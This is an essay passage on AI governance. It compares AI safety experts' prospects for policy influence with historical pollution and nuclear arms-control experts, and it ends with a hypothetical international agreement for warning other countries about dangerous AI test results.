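Scientists gained influence in Mediterranean ministries partly because ministers knew they did not understand pollution. Political leaders are uncertain about AI too. The British prime minister has publicly quoted his testers' doubts, Trump has commissioned a study, and ABC News describes growing public anxiety about AI agents that nobody controls. Optimists can reasonably expect further shocks to make leaders more willing to listen to experts.

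That uncertainty has limits, because leaders can be unsure how dangerous a model is and still be certain that they do not want a rival to have a better one. Trump's stated purpose for the task force is that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Experts can change such a leader's view of the risks without changing the goal. Algeria's government, by contrast, came to want pollution control itself.

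The Mediterranean scientists also had few competitors. AI safety experts clearly do not meet this condition, because they compete with companies that know their own models best, intelligence services with secret evidence, and cybersecurity specialists who dispute how unusual those models are. The best reply is that competing claims make independent testers more valuable. British ministers could check within days what Anthropic said about Mythos, while the Federal Reserve was warning banks about a model it could not examine. Even OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give their testing center more money and support. But testers who depend on companies for access cannot monopolise expertise as an Egyptian marine chemist could in 1980.

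The ozone experts benefited because their opponents in the cabinet organised only after the State Department had approved an ambitious position. On AI, opponents now act before a policy exists. Trump had planned to sign a broader version of his June order on 21 May but postponed the ceremony. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he worried the policy could weaken America's technological lead. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) adds that the delay reportedly followed calls from Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. The final version imposed no mandatory licences.

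The industry is divided, though, which gives AI safety experts some powerful allies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law for the companies with the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported his earlier call for a slowdown, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

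Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He has a point, because Anthropic and its largest rivals can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a company trying to catch up, and they employ many of the people qualified to design them. But the government could use such a law to stop Anthropic's own training, and the waiting period would most delay whichever company had the strongest model. That makes the proposal look more sincere than Sacks suggests.

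The charge could hurt AI safety experts even if it is unfair to Amodei. If the public sees an AI company's proposal as self-serving, officials who favour the same rules will look like the company's allies. The danger of capture would also grow after a law passed, because the government would need evaluators, and many of the best candidates would come from the companies or hope to work there later. A ban on moving directly between government and the companies might protect evaluators' independence, but it would make them harder to hire.

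Greek and Israeli diplomats left the Mediterranean talks to environment officials, probably because the subject seemed minor. AI is now too important to delegate this way. The American Treasury secretary leads the talks with China, and the June directive treated advanced models as something foreigners should not have. Foreign ministries still leave technical work among friendly countries to the institutes, since a testing guide doesn't bind any government. Britain's institute has more scope because Burnham wants its proposals for the G20, but he is running that diplomacy himself.

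Experts also gained lasting influence where their offices acquired regulatory power. The EU's AI Office has such power and the British government is seeking some, so AI safety experts could plausibly gain authority in at least two jurisdictions. A law like the one Amodei proposes could make the United States another. But it would not necessarily put those experts in charge, because Trump has already given the NSA's director the job of deciding which models need attention, and he could give the same official the power to block training. Supporters of the law should therefore care which office would hold that power as well as how strong it is.

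Of these five conditions, only leaders' uncertainty is widespread. AI safety experts have a fair chance of keeping some authority in the UK and the EU for several years. Their prospects are much poorer in the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models.

### The nuclear precedent

These prospects are worse than the history of nuclear arms control might have suggested. In *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), Matthijs Maas drew three lessons from that history. The first two were that norms backed by institutions can slow the spread of weapons, and that organised epistemic communities can help bring about arms control. The third was a warning that many military uses of AI will remain open to "normal accidents", failures that arise from interactions between a complex system's parts even when nobody has been careless.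 A promise of "meaningful human control" would then give little protection, which is a reason for caution about the recent understanding between Trump and Xi.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) revisited the experts who prepared the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They attributed the experts' success to agreement on concrete goals, a public argument about ethics, and links to both American officials and Soviet scientists. They feared that officials would treat a divided AI community as a collection of interest groups, and that rival communities might organise faster and establish less helpful ways of seeing AI.

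Stix and Maas proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which people support the same measure for different reasons and leave their deeper dispute aside. For example, a researcher worried about discrimination and another worried about extinction could both want government testers to see a model before its release. Stix and Maas overstate how united the arms controllers were, since some founders of the arms control community came to support missile defence. That disunity strengthens the case for their proposal, because the arms controllers influenced a treaty without settling all their disagreements.

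Some changes since 2019 favour Maas's argument. Many countries now have AI safety institutes, which none had then. Arms control specialists also still look to expert networks. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) calls on governments, companies, security experts and a "global epistemic community concerned with human survival" to shape AI together. But it concedes that AI is poorly suited to treaties that cover capabilities states can define, limit and monitor.

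In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast AI with nuclear weapons, drawing partly on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, which require large physical facilities. AI is digital, private companies lead its development, and it can change substantially while diplomats are still negotiating about it.

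Verification is another problem. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. No measurement of an AI model would convince experts on both sides in the same way. The nuclear precedent has also weakened, because the New START treaty, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

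The kind of uncertainty also differs. Nuclear theorists like Thomas Schelling had few competitors because nobody had practical experience of their subject. Officials have decades of experience with cyberattacks and can consult specialists in them. Loss of control over AI is more like nuclear war in this respect. AI safety experts would be hardest to replace on that risk, but it is also the one on which they have the weakest evidence and disagree most.

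Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for limits on AI. They see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, which reduce risk by making governments more open with one another. An agreement to share warnings would be one such measure, and it would require less of governments than a limit on training.

### A hypothetical agreement on dangerous test results

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety plans concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how to respond together when prevention fails. He draws on models from three other fields. In critical infrastructure, a lead agency for each sector brings owners and operators together through permanent channels for sharing information. International health rules require governments to report outbreaks within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency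 gives them a common scale for nuclear incidents. He also proposes that governments and companies file plans in advance stating what they would do in particular emergencies.

Suppose officials in three countries have drafted an agreement to warn each other about dangerous AI models. Country A has the leading AI companies, B has a good testing institute but few companies, and C is A's main rival. Under the draft, if a government's testers find that a model can take over a defended computer network without human help, they class it as level 3, and the government must tell the other two within 24 hours. Each government has also filed a plan for what it would do with such a warning.

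In the first scenario, the agreement has supporters in office only in A. On Monday, A's testers find that an unreleased model reaches level 3. The head of their office, who helped draft the agreement, wants to send the warning. Intelligence officials object that C would learn from it how far A's companies have got. She persuades the head of government, and the warning goes out on Tuesday morning.

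In B the warning reaches a diplomat who has never heard of the scale and forwards it to the trade ministry. Officials in C suspect that A is exaggerating to justify new export controls. Neither government acts. On Friday criminals use a stolen copy of the model to shut down hospitals in B. A's intelligence officials can now argue that sending the warning gave away a secret and protected nobody, and the head of government sides with them the next time.

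In another version of this scenario, all three capitals have supporters. The official in B who receives the warning helped to write the scale. He asks A which products were vulnerable and tells hospitals to disconnect them. His government approved this response when it filed its plan, so he does not need to wait for a cabinet meeting. The attack still happens on Friday, but it shuts down far fewer hospitals.

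C's official has run the same test on her own country's models, so she can assure her superiors that the result is credible and get a warning to C's banks. But she can't stop C's intelligence service from looking for the same flaws to use against A. A's officials know this, so their message to C leaves out the technical details that would have helped the banks most.

The agreement would also have to survive changes of government. Suppose each of the three countries has an 80 per cent chance of still having supporters in office after five years, and that these chances are independent. The chance that all three still have them is about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and the chance that at least two do is about 90 per cent. An agreement that any two members can keep operating would therefore be much more likely to last than one that needs support in all three.

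This would not help much if A itself left, because most of the results worth reporting come from models built there. A law requiring A's testers to send a warning without asking permission would protect the agreement better than more supporters abroad would. To pass it, A's leaders would have to overrule their own intelligence officials before the next crisis.
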